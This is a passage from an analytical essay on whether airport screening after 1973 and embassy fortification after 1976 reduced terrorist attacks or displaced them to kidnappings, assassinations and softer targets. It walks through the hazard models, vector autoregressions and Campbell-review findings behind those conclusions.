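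Minor also considered whether hijacking was a symptom of social unrest that faded as the United States left Vietnam. He found only four hijackings with any connection to the war. The worst riots and demonstrations had ended well before hijackings collapsed.

### The days between hijackings

Landes's data stop less than four years after screening began. Dugan and colleagues used a longer series, with 826 hijacking attempts around the world from 1947 to 1985, and modelled the days between them. Their method, a Cox proportional hazards model, estimates the hazard, which is roughly the probability that the next attempt will happen today if it has not happened yet:

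h(Y) = λ₀(Y) · exp(β₁·policies + β₂·purpose + β₃·context)

Y is the number of days since the last attempt, and λ₀ is a baseline hazard that can take any shape. Purpose means what the hijacker wanted, and context includes the year and whether recent hijackings had succeeded. A coefficient β multiplies the hazard by e^β. For all hijackings, the coefficient for the early 1973 measures is −0.949, so the hazard fell by 61 per cent (e^−0.949 ≈ 0.39). If the hazard had been a constant 5 per cent a day before the measures, the average wait for the next hijacking would have grown from 20 days to about 52.

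The table shows the other coefficients converted in the same way. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Hijackings | Attempts | Coefficient | Change in hazard | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −0.949 | −61% | −72% to −46% |
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| From other airports | 556 | −0.653 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
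| To Cuba | 272 | −0.967 | −62% | −84% to −11% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 | −47% | −76% to +17% |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −0.996 | −63% | −74% to −47% |

The fall was largest for flights from US airports, which all began compulsory searches at once. This is what one would expect if the searches reduced hijackings. The hazard for hijackings to Cuba fell by about as much as the hazard for all hijackings. If the US-Cuban agreement had been the main cause, hijackings to Cuba should have fallen more than the others, but the range of estimates for them is too wide to rule that out. The effect of the police at the checkpoints is harder to separate from the effect of the searches, so the estimates are best read as the combined effect of both.

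The method's results for two other policies help show how far to trust it. The pattern after Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970 is plausible. The hazard fell by 34 per cent for hijackings to Cuba and by 39 per cent for hijackings of flights from US airports, over half of which went to Cuba, but it did not fall significantly for flights from other countries.

The result for the FAA's order of early 1972 makes much less sense. The order applied only to US airports, yet the hazard then roughly doubled there and fell by 40 per cent everywhere else. Dugan and colleagues suggest that hijackers may not have noticed the tighter screening, whereas they could hardly miss a metal detector. This could explain why the order failed to reduce US hijackings, but not why they increased or why foreign ones fell. The more likely explanation is that the order happened to coincide with the rush of ransom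 hijackings after D. B. Cooper, so the model's estimate of the order's effect included the rush.

The same coincidence affects the estimate for 1973. The model measures the 80 per cent fall at US airports from the unusually high level of 1972. The fall is about 60 per cent when measured from the level before the 1972 order. The comparison also assumes that the hazard at US airports would otherwise have kept rising by nearly 8 per cent a year. Hijackings from US airports returned to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, about as many as in 1968, even though passengers were still searched. The 1973 measures therefore reduced hijackings for several years and probably kept the rate lower than it would otherwise have been, but they did not end hijacking.

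### A fall that began in 1972

The FAA's list of airliner hijackings includes six in the first quarter of 1972, eleven in the second, eight in the third and two in the fourth. There were none between 18 August and 29 October. Hijackings had therefore already declined before compulsory screening began, but the yearly totals of 27 in 1972 and one in 1973 make it look as if they were still at their peak.

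The FAA's August 1972 rule on passengers who fitted the hijacker profile could help explain the lull, since it took effect at about the right time. Dugan and colleagues found no effect of the rule in a preliminary analysis and left it out, but they acknowledge that their estimate for early 1973 may include some of its effect. The failure of earlier hijackings may also have deterred people. Landes thought that by the end of 1972 parachute hijackers had such a poor record, with most of those caught receiving long sentences, that nobody considered another attempt worthwhile.

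Hijackings had fallen before and then risen again. *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner 2013) describes how airlines began using the profile voluntarily in November 1969. Cleaners started finding guns and knives in the potted plants outside terminals, and US hijackings dropped to one in January 1970 and one in February. But by the end of 1970 there had been 25 hijackings of US airliners. Hijackings might also have risen again after the lull of autumn 1972 if screening had not become compulsory.

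Contagion could explain both the lulls and the surges. Dugan and colleagues summarise a 1986 study by Holden of hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972. Holden estimated that each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts of the same type, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful hijacking for ransom led to two, with a median delay of 44 days. Unsuccessful hijackings had no such effect.

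On these figures, making a hijacking fail also prevents the attempts its success would have inspired. Suppose a share s of attempts succeed and each success inspires 0.75 more attempts. One original attempt then leads to 0.75s copies, which lead to copies of their own, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.75s) attempts including the original. When 83 per cent of attempts succeed, as on US airliners in 1969, the total is about 2.6. At 30 per cent, the 1972 figure, it is 1.3. Falling success could therefore have halved the number of hijackings without deterring anyone who thought of the idea independently. The 1973 measures lowered the probability of success further; Dugan and colleagues estimate that it fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for a typical hijacking from a US airport.

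Contagion is thus partly an alternative explanation to screening and partly a way screening worked. The events of late 1972 slightly favour screening. On 29 October four men shot their way onto an aircraft in Houston and reached Cuba, and on 10 November three others flew to Havana after extorting $2 million. By Holden's averages, these two successes should have inspired two or three more attempts, but the FAA lists only one airliner hijacking in the following 15 months. Chance could easily produce such a small shortfall, but hijackings do not seem to have declined because there were no recent successes to copy.

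Dugan and colleagues' evidence on contagion is harder to interpret. They found that a cluster of recent successes raised the hazard, which agrees with Holden. They also report that two attempts close together, successful or not, lowered it. But their coefficient for the number of days since the previous attempt is negative, which appears to mean that a short gap raised the hazard. If attempts cluster for reasons the model leaves out, its standard errors will be too small and the ranges in the table too narrow.

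### Terrorists and other hijackers

*A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007* (Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, 2011) classified only 122 of 1,019 hijackings worldwide as terrorist, and only nine of the 275 that began in the United States. Worldwide, non-terrorist hijackings fell from 80 in 1969 to 49 in 1972 and 14 in 1973. Non-terrorist hijackings therefore accounted for most of the overall decline.

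Minor thought it unlikely that would-be hijackers would turn to other crimes. Psychological studies described most hijackers as half-hearted and badly prepared, and many had acted on short notice after seeing a hijacking in the news. Hijackings were too rare compared with other violent crimes for him to test this statistically, but his view is plausible, especially for hijackers who only wanted transport and had no use for a kidnapping.

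Dugan and colleagues report that security measures including metal detectors significantly reduced non-terrorist hijackings but had no impact on terrorist ones. They had predicted something similar, reasoning that a person willing to die for a cause has little fear of prison. They come close to concluding that terrorist groups kept hijacking as before. If so, the metal detectors gave these groups no reason to switch tactics, and a rise in other terrorist attacks after 1973 would need a different explanation.

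Dugan and colleagues found only weak evidence that the measures affected terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings differently. They estimated a fall of 63 per cent in non-terrorist hijackings and 47 per cent in terrorist ones. The estimate for terrorists is much less precise because there were only 123 cases, but it narrowly missed their 5 per cent significance threshold, with a p-value of about 0.06. They also tested the difference between the two groups directly, which is the right way to find out whether the groups responded differently, and obtained z = 0.78. A gap at least this large would appear more than 40 per cent of the time if the measures had affected both groups equally. They describe the support for their prediction as weak, but their abstract and conclusions do not mention this.

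The study may also have missed an effect on terrorists because it used a single start date for metal detectors. Only five of the terrorist hijackings in the study began in the United States. The others began in countries that introduced detectors on their own schedules, but the model assumes they were in place everywhere from 5 February 1973. Counting unprotected airports as protected would usually make the measures look less effective than they were. Dugan and colleagues tried later dates and still found no significant effect, but any single date will be wrong for many countries.

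Terrorists may be harder to stop than other hijackers because they more often act in groups and carry several types of weapon. Fahey and colleagues found that terrorists carried out 4 per cent of hijackings by one person and 34 per cent of those by five or more. They also carried out 24 per cent of hijackings involving several types of weapon, compared with 5.5 per cent of those involving none. An armed group has more ways to get past a checkpoint or fight its way through, as terrorists did at Rome airport in December 1973. Some people acting alone were just as determined. In February 1974 Samuel Byck killed an airport policeman and a co-pilot while trying to hijack an airliner in Baltimore.

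The evidence is consistent with anything from a fall of about three-quarters in terrorist hijackings to a small rise, and the best estimate is a fall of around half. Even a large fall would mean few hijackings prevented, because Fahey and colleagues counted no more than 12 terrorist hijackings worldwide in any year. Unless terrorists would otherwise have hijacked more aircraft than ever before, the measures of 1973 prevented at most about nine a year, and probably no more than five or six. A group could have replaced one hijacking with several attacks that took fewer resources, but if kidnappings and other attacks rose by much more than the number of hijackings prevented, substitution is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

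## Whether kidnappings and other attacks rose after metal detectors

Hostage-taking away from aircraft rose sharply in the three years after airports began searching every passenger in January 1973, while aircraft hijackings dropped steeply. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler show both changes in a plot of ITERATE's counts for 1968-1990. The non-aircraft count combines kidnappings, hijackings of buses, trains and boats, and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Substitution probably explains part of the rise. But the evidence does not support the claim that each hijacking prevented led to one attack of another kind, because most of the people who stopped hijacking aircraft were not terrorists and terrorism was changing for other reasons at about the same time.

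### Separate equations for each kind of attack

Landes studied only hijackings, so he could not tell whether other attacks rose as hijackings fell. Cauley and Im (1988), in *Intervention Policy Analysis of Skyjackings and Other Terrorist Incidents*, applied interrupted time series analysis to several kinds of attack, including hijackings, hostage-taking, barricade missions and attacks on diplomats. Their data ran from 1968 to 1979, covering five years before compulsory airport screening and seven years after it. They tested the effects of screening, the extra embassy security of 1976 and a 1977 United Nations convention on crimes against diplomats. They raised the possibility that screening had led attackers to switch from hijacking to other modes.

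Cauley then worked with Enders and Sandler on two papers published in 1990. In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), they extended the period to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and increased other kinds of hostage-taking. International agreements had no discernible effect, so the method does not produce an effect for every date tested. This is a weak check, because a convention may change nothing that a terrorist would notice, and hostage-taking may have had other reasons to rise in 1973 that were absent in 1977.

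The same paper also reports that after the surge of attacks that followed the 1986 US air raid on Libya, attacks that use many resources stayed below their earlier level for some time, while threats and hoaxes, which need hardly any, became more common. Sandler and colleagues describe this as substitution too. But a group that had used up its people and money in the surge would also make more threats and fewer attacks, even if no attack mode had become harder relative to the others. A change in the mix of attacks therefore does not, by itself, show that hardening caused it.

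In *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies*, Enders, Cauley and Sandler (1990) compared metal detectors with three later US policies and separated each policy's short-, medium- and long-run effects. They judged metal detectors the most successful of the four. This is compatible with substitution, since a policy can greatly reduce the attacks it targets and still push some attackers towards other kinds of attack.

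All this work treated each attack mode largely separately. An analyst would estimate one equation for hijackings and another for kidnappings, then compare how each changed in 1973. If hijackings fell and kidnappings rose, that looked like substitution, but the equations did not link the two.

### Connecting the equations

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, connected them with a vector autoregression, or VAR. This is a set of equations in which each attack mode depends on its own past values and on those of the other modes. With a policy added, and with only one past quarter to keep it short, a VAR is

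y(t) = a + A·y(t−1) + C·P(t) + e(t)

This extends the earlier equation for a single series. y(t) is a list of the counts of attack modes such as hijackings and kidnappings, P(t) is the switch variable for the policy, and C lists the policy's immediate effect on each mode. The constants a and the chance variation e(t) are now lists too. A is a square table of coefficients. Its diagonal entries are the share of each mode's count that carries over into the next quarter, and the other entries are the effect of one mode's count on a different mode in that next quarter.

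Take an invented example with two modes. Let h and k be the numbers of hijackings and kidnappings, measured as differences from their averages before the policy, and leave out chance variation:

h(t) = 0.3·h(t−1) − 6·P(t)

k(t) = 0.4·k(t−1) − 0.1·h(t−1) + 2·P(t)

In the first quarter of the policy, there are 6 fewer hijackings and 2 more kidnappings than before. In the second quarter, kidnappings are 3.4 above their level before the policy. Of that increase, 0.8 carries over from the first quarter, 0.6 comes from the drop of 6 hijackings, and 2 comes directly from the policy. The table shows both modes until their levels stop changing. Its last column is the displacement ratio, the number of extra attacks of other kinds divided by the number of attacks prevented.

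| Quarter of the policy | Change in hijackings | Change in kidnappings | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6.0 | +2.0 | 0.33 |
| Second | −7.8 | +3.4 | 0.44 |
| Third | −8.3 | +4.1 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | −8.5 | +4.5 | 0.53 |
| Long run | −8.6 | +4.8 | 0.56 |

The long-run figures follow from the fact that the counts eventually stop changing. If d is the lasting change, then this quarter's d equals last quarter's, so d = A·d + C. Solving for d gives

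d = (I − A)^−1·C

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For hijackings this works out at −6/(1 − 0.3), or −8.6. For kidnappings it is (2 + 0.1 × 8.6)/(1 − 0.4), or 4.8. Someone who looked only at the first quarter would conclude that one extra kidnapping replaced every three hijackings, when the lasting ratio is more than one to two.

About 3.3 of the 4.8 extra kidnappings come from the policy's direct coefficient of 2, and the other 1.4 come from the coefficient of −0.1 that links kidnappings to earlier hijackings. The estimate of −0.1 uses every quarter in the data, including those before 1973, so it can reflect a general tendency for kidnappings to rise when hijackings are low. The estimate of 2 depends on what changed when the policy began, so it includes the effect of anything else that raised kidnappings from that date onwards.

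A VAR therefore describes substitution in more detail than separate equations can, but it is no better at ruling out coincidence. The −0.1 coefficient measures only whether past hijackings help predict kidnappings, and a third factor that affects the two modes at different times could produce the same value.

The long-run effect also depends on the carry-over. If the carry-over for kidnappings were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the lasting increase would be 3.6, not 4.8. The carry-over probably varies. According to an abstract on the University of Alabama's *Working Papers > Terrorism* page, Enders and Sandler later found that a rise in hostage-taking tends to last if terrorism was low when it began, but not if terrorism was already high. A VAR with fixed coefficients averages over these conditions.

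Another difficulty is that a VAR has many coefficients to estimate. With five attack modes and four past quarters of each, every equation has 20, plus the constant and the policy variables. ITERATE begins in 1968, so it covers only 20 quarters before compulsory screening. Later quarters help to estimate how attacks carry over from one quarter to the next, but they add no data on terrorism before screening.

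### Results of the 1993 study

Enders and Sandler tested six policies using quarterly data for 1968-1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that barricade missions, kidnappings and assassinations increased. They also found that fortifying embassies separately affected barricade missions and assassinations.

The increases in kidnappings and barricade missions fit the theory well. Like hijackings, both give attackers hostages to bargain with and require a team to guard them. In a later survey of this research, Enders concludes that attackers switch most readily between modes with similar logistics. The increase in assassinations fits less well, because an assassination takes planning and weapons but leaves attackers with nobody to exchange for prisoners or money. This increase might mean that some groups mainly wanted attention. It might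 also mean that terrorists were becoming more active and more violent in general, in which case kidnappings might have risen even without metal detectors.

Airport searches could explain the fall in diplomatic incidents if hijackings and attacks on diplomats were complements, for instance because ransoms from hijackings paid for other operations. A simpler possibility is that embassies were getting harder to attack at the same time, as the State Department began improving their defences after the Khartoum killings of 1973. A policy variable that switches on in early 1973 and stays on would also pick up much of the effect of these improvements, so the estimated effect of airport screening on attacks against diplomats may be partly an effect of embassy security.

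### The Campbell review

By the mid-2000s there were barely enough studies to combine. *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a Campbell review, which searches the literature by fixed rules and includes only evaluations that meet a stated standard. Among more than 20,000 items on terrorism, the review found 354 with any sign of an evaluation and seven that were at least moderately rigorous. Most of the rest described a programme, gave opinions about it or asserted that it worked without testing it.

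The seven studies contained 86 findings because most of them tested several policies, outcomes and periods. Of the 28 findings on airport security, 12 showed a significant fall in attacks, 13 showed a significant rise and three showed no significant change. The direction depended mostly on which type of attack was counted. According to Lum and colleagues, all 12 declines were in hijackings and all 13 increases were in other attacks.

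This description seems to conflict with the 1993 study, which also linked metal detectors to fewer diplomatic incidents. Perhaps the reviewers judged that decline too uncertain to count, or classified it differently. If they left out a real decline in one kind of attack, their average for non-hijacking attacks is too high.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, gives the review's pooled results. On average, tighter airport security reduced hijackings by 6.25 per period (a quarter in most of the studies) and increased other incidents by 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant, but the effect on hijackings and other incidents combined was not.

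These averages measure the size of a typical finding, so the true number of extra attacks could be quite different from 6.8. If a study found four extra kidnappings and three extra assassinations a quarter, its average finding would be 3.5, although there were seven extra attacks. If another found four extra kidnappings and five extra hostage-takings of all kinds, including the kidnappings, its average would be 4.5, although there were five extra attacks. The outcomes that the reviewers pooled included assassinations, bombings, hostage-taking and deaths, which also overlap, since a kidnapping in which the hostage dies can count as both hostage-taking and a fatal incident.

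The pooled results also look more precise than they are. Five of the seven studies dealt with airport security, but Landes's covered only hijackings, so the evidence on other attacks comes from the remaining four. Cauley, Enders or Sandler wrote or co-wrote each of those. The periods they study overlap heavily, and Enders and Sandler used ITERATE data throughout. CrimeSolutions lists the data as covering 1968-1988 for four of the five studies, including Landes's, whose data actually begin in 1961, and 1970-1996 for the fifth.

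Compulsory screening began in the United States only once, so all four studies rely on the same events. If something else raised kidnappings in 1973, all four would wrongly attribute the increase to metal detectors, and averaging their results would not remove the error. Pooling formulas usually treat findings as independent, so they would understate the uncertainty here. Reanalysing the same events with better methods was still a reasonable way to check whether the result held.

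### Was substitution one for one?

*Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama news article by Bocchino, reports that Enders detected "a 1-1 substitution" from hijackings into other complex attacks such as kidnappings. It adds that metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. The wording is Bocchino's paraphrase of Enders, and the article gives no estimate or margin of error for the substitution.

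The pooled figures do not support the claim, even though dividing 6.8 by 6.25 gives a displacement ratio of about 1.1. The figure of 6.8 is not a count of extra attacks, so the ratio has no clear meaning. Even if both figures were true totals, they would not show that hijackers had switched to kidnapping.

This is because many of the hijackings that disappeared from the ITERATE data were by people who had no reason to switch to other kinds of attack. Hijackings in those data fell by 6.25 a quarter, or 25 a year, whereas Fahey and colleagues' counts imply that the 1973 measures prevented at most about nine terrorist hijackings a year, and probably no more than six. ITERATE uses a broader definition. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that it counts a domestic US flight as transnational terrorism if a hijacker diverts it to Cuba for political purposes, including asylum.

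If other attacks rose by 6.8 a quarter, or about 27 a year, terrorists would have had to replace each prevented hijacking with at least three other attacks, and more probably four or five, to account for the whole increase. They could have done so if the other attacks required far fewer resources. This is plausible for small bombings but less so for kidnappings, which need a hiding place, guards and often months of negotiation. It seems more likely that part of the increase was unrelated to the metal detectors.

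The claim about the total number of incidents is also weaker than it seems. ITERATE records about 95 transnational incidents a quarter in the early and middle 1970s, and bombings make up more than half of all incidents over its whole period. A drop of 6.25 hijackings is less than 7 per cent of that quarterly total. If incidents occurred independently, chance alone would typically move the total by about ten, the square root of 95.

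Suppose there had been no substitution, so that the total truly fell by 6.25. An analyst comparing the 20 quarters before screening with the 12 quarters after it would get a standard error of about 3.6 for the difference, and would find a statistically significant fall only about four times in ten. Real attacks come in waves, which would make the fall even harder to detect. The total might therefore well show no significant change whether replacement was full, partial or absent.

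### What else changed in the 1970s

The strongest rival explanation is that terrorist groups were growing. In September 1972, four months before compulsory screening, Palestinian terrorists took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics. The attack received worldwide attention and may have encouraged other groups to seize hostages. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite the German police's treatment of the hostage-takers as an example of force that brought Palestinian groups more recruits. Israel also began retaliatory raids that month. More recruits would have increased every kind of attack still available to the groups, while the searches held hijackings down.

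The budget model shows how this could look like substitution. In the earlier example, a group with an elasticity of substitution of 1 cut its hijackings from five to 2.5 when their price doubled and kept its kidnappings at five. If its budget also grows from 100 to 140, it spends 70 on each mode, which pays for 3.5 hijackings and seven kidnappings. Hijackings have then fallen by 1.5 and kidnappings have risen by two, which is the pattern that researchers look for, but the larger budget caused the whole rise in kidnappings and the metal detectors caused none of it.

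Enders and Sandler's later work suggests that other changes were under way. In *After 9/11*, they searched the data for lasting changes instead of starting from a policy date, and found them in the mid-1970s and the 1990s. The mid-1970s change could be a delayed effect of metal detectors, if groups needed time to learn how to kidnap, but it could equally come from new groups or new conflicts.

The exact date matters because a policy variable that stays switched on will also capture later changes. If kidnappings had not changed in 1973 or 1974, but had then been six a quarter higher from the start of 1975 until the end of 1988, a simple comparison of the periods before and after January 1973 would still find an average increase of 5.25 a quarter. Controlling for carry-over from one quarter to the next would not necessarily correct this. A good test would therefore check whether kidnappings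 rose soon after the searches began and whether 1973 fits better than other starting dates.

The three-year rise in other hostage-taking is ambiguous for the same reason. In the VAR example, kidnappings complete more than nine-tenths of their increase within a year, because only 40 per cent of each quarter's count carries over to the next. A rise that continues for three years requires more persistence, slow learning, or a further cause. Theory allows for slow learning, so the delay is at most weak evidence against substitution, but it also gives unrelated events more time to affect the result.

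Hijackings rose again from 1978 to 1981, after attackers found ways around the detectors, including plastic guns and bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable. This rise offers another possible test of substitution. If terrorists had been kidnapping people because they could not hijack aircraft, some should have switched back. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler observe that hijackings and other hostage-taking often moved in opposite directions between 1968 and 1990, which they regard as a sign of substitution.

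This second change is useful because it does not depend on what happened in January 1973. But many hijackers at the start of the 1980s were individuals on flights along the US East Coast who wanted asylum in Cuba. They had not been kidnapping diplomats before, so their hijackings could not have caused kidnappings to fall. World totals can move in opposite directions even when no attacker switches, so researchers need to know who carried out the attacks to tell whether any did.

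### Following the groups that attacked aircraft

Criminologists expected less substitution than economists did, because research on ordinary crime had often found that blocking one opportunity did not simply move offenders to another, and that crimes the measure did not target sometimes fell as well. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, tested whether the same was true of terrorism. Hsu used the Global Terrorism Database to look for changes in attackers' weapons, targets and attack modes after three measures that reduced opportunities for attack.

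Hsu fitted an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model to each series. This model predicts a count from its earlier values and from recent chance shocks. If the series has a trend, the model can use changes from one period to the next. Hsu added the policy as a before-and-after variable and concluded that the measures were effective and that, in most cases, displacement did not follow.

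The qualifier "in most cases" allows for some displacement, and the choice of data may explain part of the difference from Enders and Sandler's results. The many domestic bombings in the Global Terrorism Database could hide a switch by a few international groups, and the database's early records omit some hostage-taking, which they found had increased. A change that is not statistically significant may also be real, especially when the counts are small.

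Hsu and the criminologist Robert Apel then narrowed the question to airport metal detectors and to terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. This excludes the fugitives and lone ransom-seekers, who could not be expected to take up terrorism, and new groups that had never attacked an aircraft and so had nothing to switch from. An increase in kidnappings by the remaining groups would be much better evidence of substitution than an increase in the world total.

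They again used interrupted time series and looked at attack modes, types of target and weapons. Among these groups, some alternatives to the attacks that the detectors blocked became more common (displacement), while others became less common (diffusion of benefits). The result contradicts both the view that terrorists always replace a blocked attack and the view that they hardly ever do.

The theory allows both responses within the same group. The group has a reason to switch to something similar, such as seizing a building, but losing hijackings also leaves it with fewer resources, so it may have to give up some other attacks. Hsu and Apel's mixed results are what we would expect if both processes were at work, although we cannot tell from their counts alone which process caused which change.

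Following the same groups still leaves some problems. The database starts in 1970, so it has only 12 quarters before compulsory screening, and hostage-taking, the most relevant outcome, is undercounted. Choosing groups by their earlier attacks also tends to select them when they are unusually active. Some would have declined after 1973 anyway because of arrests, splits or lost support, and their decline would look like diffusion of benefits. Others were still growing, and their growth would look like displacement.

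Comparing groups that had attacked aviation with similar groups that never had would help to separate these possibilities. Metal detectors would be an unlikely cause if kidnappings rose by the same amount in both sets of groups after 1973, but substitution would be much more convincing if they rose only among groups that used to attack aircraft. The comparison would have to match groups by region and age, since Palestinian and Latin American organisations after the Munich attack faced different governments and had different reasons to take hostages.

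## Whether fortified embassies moved attacks to people and softer targets

Embassies provide a second test of whether hardening moves attacks elsewhere. A group that could no longer get into an American embassy might shoot a diplomat on his way home, attack an embassy with weaker defences, or attack ordinary Americans abroad. Accounts of embassy security often group these three responses together. An article from the NSF, the US government's science-funding agency, quotes Sandler as saying that terrorists "just substituted places and people who were less protected", which could mean any of them. Each response needs separate evidence because the remedies differ; an armoured car, for example, protects an ambassador but not a tourist or another country's embassy.

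Attacks on American diplomatic targets seem to have fallen after the United States began spending more on embassy security in 1976, and there are some signs that attackers turned to less protected embassies. The evidence that they moved from buildings to diplomats is weaker than usually claimed. Attacks on diplomats outside embassies had begun years earlier, and there were too few to have replaced many attacks on buildings.

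### From buildings to diplomats

In their 1993 VAR study, Enders and Sandler found that fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that terrorist attacks on US diplomatic targets fell by about 60 per cent, from about eight a quarter before October 1976 to just over three afterwards. He adds that assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside secured compounds increased, but does not say by how much.

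Descriptions of the victims vary. Enders and Sandler's abstract refers to assassinations in general, Sandler to diplomats and soldiers, and Bocchino to "U.S. protected persons". Most soldiers abroad do not work in embassies, so a group that shot a soldier instead of seizing an embassy had chosen a different target rather than followed the diplomats outside. The countries covered also vary. According to Lum and colleagues, only one of the 1993 models was limited to the United States. A worldwide count of assassinations would include the murder of Turkey's consul general in Los Angeles in January 1982, which had nothing to do with the fortification of American embassies. The State Department's *Accelerating Transformation*, a chapter of its security history, reports that an Armenian group claimed responsibility and demanded that Turkey admit to genocide.

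The number of attacks on diplomats outside embassies limits how much substitution there could have been. Jess Ford of the US Government Accountability Office told a 2005 hearing that terrorists had attacked 32 embassy officials outside the embassy since 1968, killing 23 of them (House Committee on Government Reform, *Overseas Security*, 2005). Enders and Sandler's data include 49 quarters after the fortification began. Even if all 32 attacks had happened in those quarters, they would have averaged only 0.65 a quarter, while attacks on diplomatic targets fell by almost five a quarter. The displacement ratio would then be about 0.13.

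The true ratio for embassy officials must be lower, since some of the best-known attacks came before 1976. GAO may have left out minor or failed attacks, which would push the true ratio back up. But any large increase in assassinations would have to be mainly among people GAO did not count, such as soldiers or other countries' diplomats. Whether a few killings could still outweigh many prevented attacks on buildings depends on how much harm the killings did and the attacks would have done.

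The increase in assassinations may also reflect a longer trend. The 1993 study covers 20 quarters before compulsory airport screening, 15 between screening and the embassy programme, and 49 after that. Suppose assassinations had risen by 0.1 every quarter for reasons unrelated to either policy. An analyst who compared the averages of the three periods would attribute 1.75 extra assassinations a quarter to metal detectors and another 3.2 to embassy fortification. As with metal detectors, allowing for carry-over would not necessarily remove the false effect.

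The fall in attacks on diplomatic targets poses a similar problem. Argentina's armed forces took power in March 1976 and crushed the guerrilla groups there, which would have made American diplomats safer however much Washington spent on fortifying embassies. The fall also looks too large to be mainly a drop in embassy seizures. *Embassies Under Siege* (Jenkins, 1981) reviewed 48 assaults on embassies of all countries between 1971 and 1980, or little more than one a quarter, so most of the attacks that stopped after 1976 must have been of other kinds, such as bombings and threats.

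### Attacks on people came first

The State Department describes a shift from attacks on diplomats towards attacks on embassy buildings. This is almost the opposite of the usual account, in which attackers move from buildings to people as the buildings become harder to enter. In the 1960s and early 1970s, terrorists generally kidnapped individual diplomats to exchange them for money, arms or prisoners, or to get publicity. By the early 1970s they were also killing diplomats. The department dates the shift towards buildings to February 1979, when Iranian guerrillas attacked the embassy in Tehran. Attacks on embassies in Pakistan, Libya, Lebanon and Kuwait followed.

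The early cases in Government Executive's *Violence Against U.S. Diplomats* (2006) fit this order. Gunmen killed the ambassador to Guatemala in his car in 1968, and kidnappers seized the ambassador to Brazil in 1969, an American aid adviser in Uruguay in 1970 and the consul general in Guadalajara in May 1973. These attackers targeted people without being prompted by fortified embassies.

The department attributes the later attacks on buildings partly to well-trained groups sponsored by Iran, Syria and Libya. Substitution from people to buildings could also have contributed, since the department's training in personal security may have made diplomats harder to kidnap. The order of events does not prove this, but it fits this explanation at least as well as the theory that fortified buildings pushed attackers towards people.

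A smaller shift from buildings to diplomats could still have happened within this larger change. Jenkins (1983), in *Diplomats on the Front Line*, reported 60 per cent more attacks in 1980-1981 than in the previous two years. Assassinations were increasing fastest, while kidnappings had not increased. This agrees with Enders and Sandler's finding on assassinations, though a surge that began in 1980 would be a late response to a policy of October 1976. The surge also included attacks on diplomats from many countries, and attacks on embassies were increasing at the same time.

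Changes in where terrorism occurred could also have altered the mix of attacks. *Terrorist Attacks Against Diplomats*, a review of 1968-1981, found almost every type of attack in every region, but some types were much more prominent in particular regions. If terrorism declined in a region known for kidnappings and grew in one known for assassinations, the world totals would look like substitution even if no group had changed its methods.

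### The mixed results for embassy protection

Measures to protect embassies and diplomats seem to have mostly failed, based on 28 findings in the Campbell review. Three findings showed a significant fall in attacks, 19 no significant change and six a significant rise. Lum and colleagues calculated an average change of −0.45 attacks per period (95 per cent confidence interval −2.17 to 1.27). They concluded that the findings gave no indication that the measures had reduced these attacks.

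That conclusion goes too far, because many of the findings concerned outcomes such as hijackings, threats, hostage-taking and deaths from terrorism in general, not attacks on embassies or diplomats. Fortifying embassies should affect hijackings only through substitution, so a lack of change in hijackings is not evidence that fortification failed. Averaging across outcomes can also hide substitution, since a fall in embassy seizures and a rise in assassinations would cancel each other out. Lum and colleagues looked for a pattern in which outcomes rose and which fell, and found none. This is some evidence against substitution, because the same review found a very clear pattern for metal detectors.

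The reviewers suggested that hardening may work better in controlled places. An airport is a more stable environment than the street outside an embassy or a diplomat's route to work. This is plausible, but Sandler's figures show a smaller difference than the counts suggest. Hijackings fell by almost 11 a quarter from a little over 16, or about two-thirds, only slightly more than the 60 per cent fall in attacks on US diplomatic targets. The 60 per cent figure appears to come from one of the two 1990 papers by Enders, Sandler and Cauley, which was not among the seven studies reviewed.

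The two 1979 attacks on the US embassy in Tehran better support the reviewers' suggestion. On 14 February, 75 guerrillas climbed the wall of the compound, and the staff retreated to a vault until an Iranian military force arrived. The State Department then added surveillance cameras, remote-controlled tear gas and heavy steel doors. Students still stormed the building on 4 November and took 63 Americans hostage. One of the hostages, Victor Tomseth, later called the modifications "meaningless" when a host government lacks the will and capacity to protect an embassy. The attackers did not need to switch targets or methods because they could still get into the fortified embassy.

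The department designed its next round of improvements mainly to gain time. Its engineers wanted doors that would resist a mob for at least 15 minutes, long enough for staff to reach a refuge that could protect them for about 12 hours. They assumed that the mob would have sledgehammers and crowbars but no explosives. Such doors make an embassy harder to seize but offer little protection against a vehicle bomb outside. Attackers could therefore change their method and keep the same target, a kind of substitution that people overlook when they discuss only the move from buildings to diplomats. Nothing indicates that the bombers of the Beirut embassy in April 1983 had first planned to seize the building, so that attack is not clearly an example.

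Few embassies received these improvements quickly. The department chose 122 high-risk posts and told Congress that it could harden 25 a year, but the number dropped to three or four. At that rate the work would have taken more than 30 years. Treating all American embassies as fortified from a single date will therefore miss most of what happened at individual posts. A better test would compare attacks on embassies that had received their new walls and doors with attacks on those still waiting, and would account for the priority the department gave to dangerous places.

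### From strong embassies to weak ones

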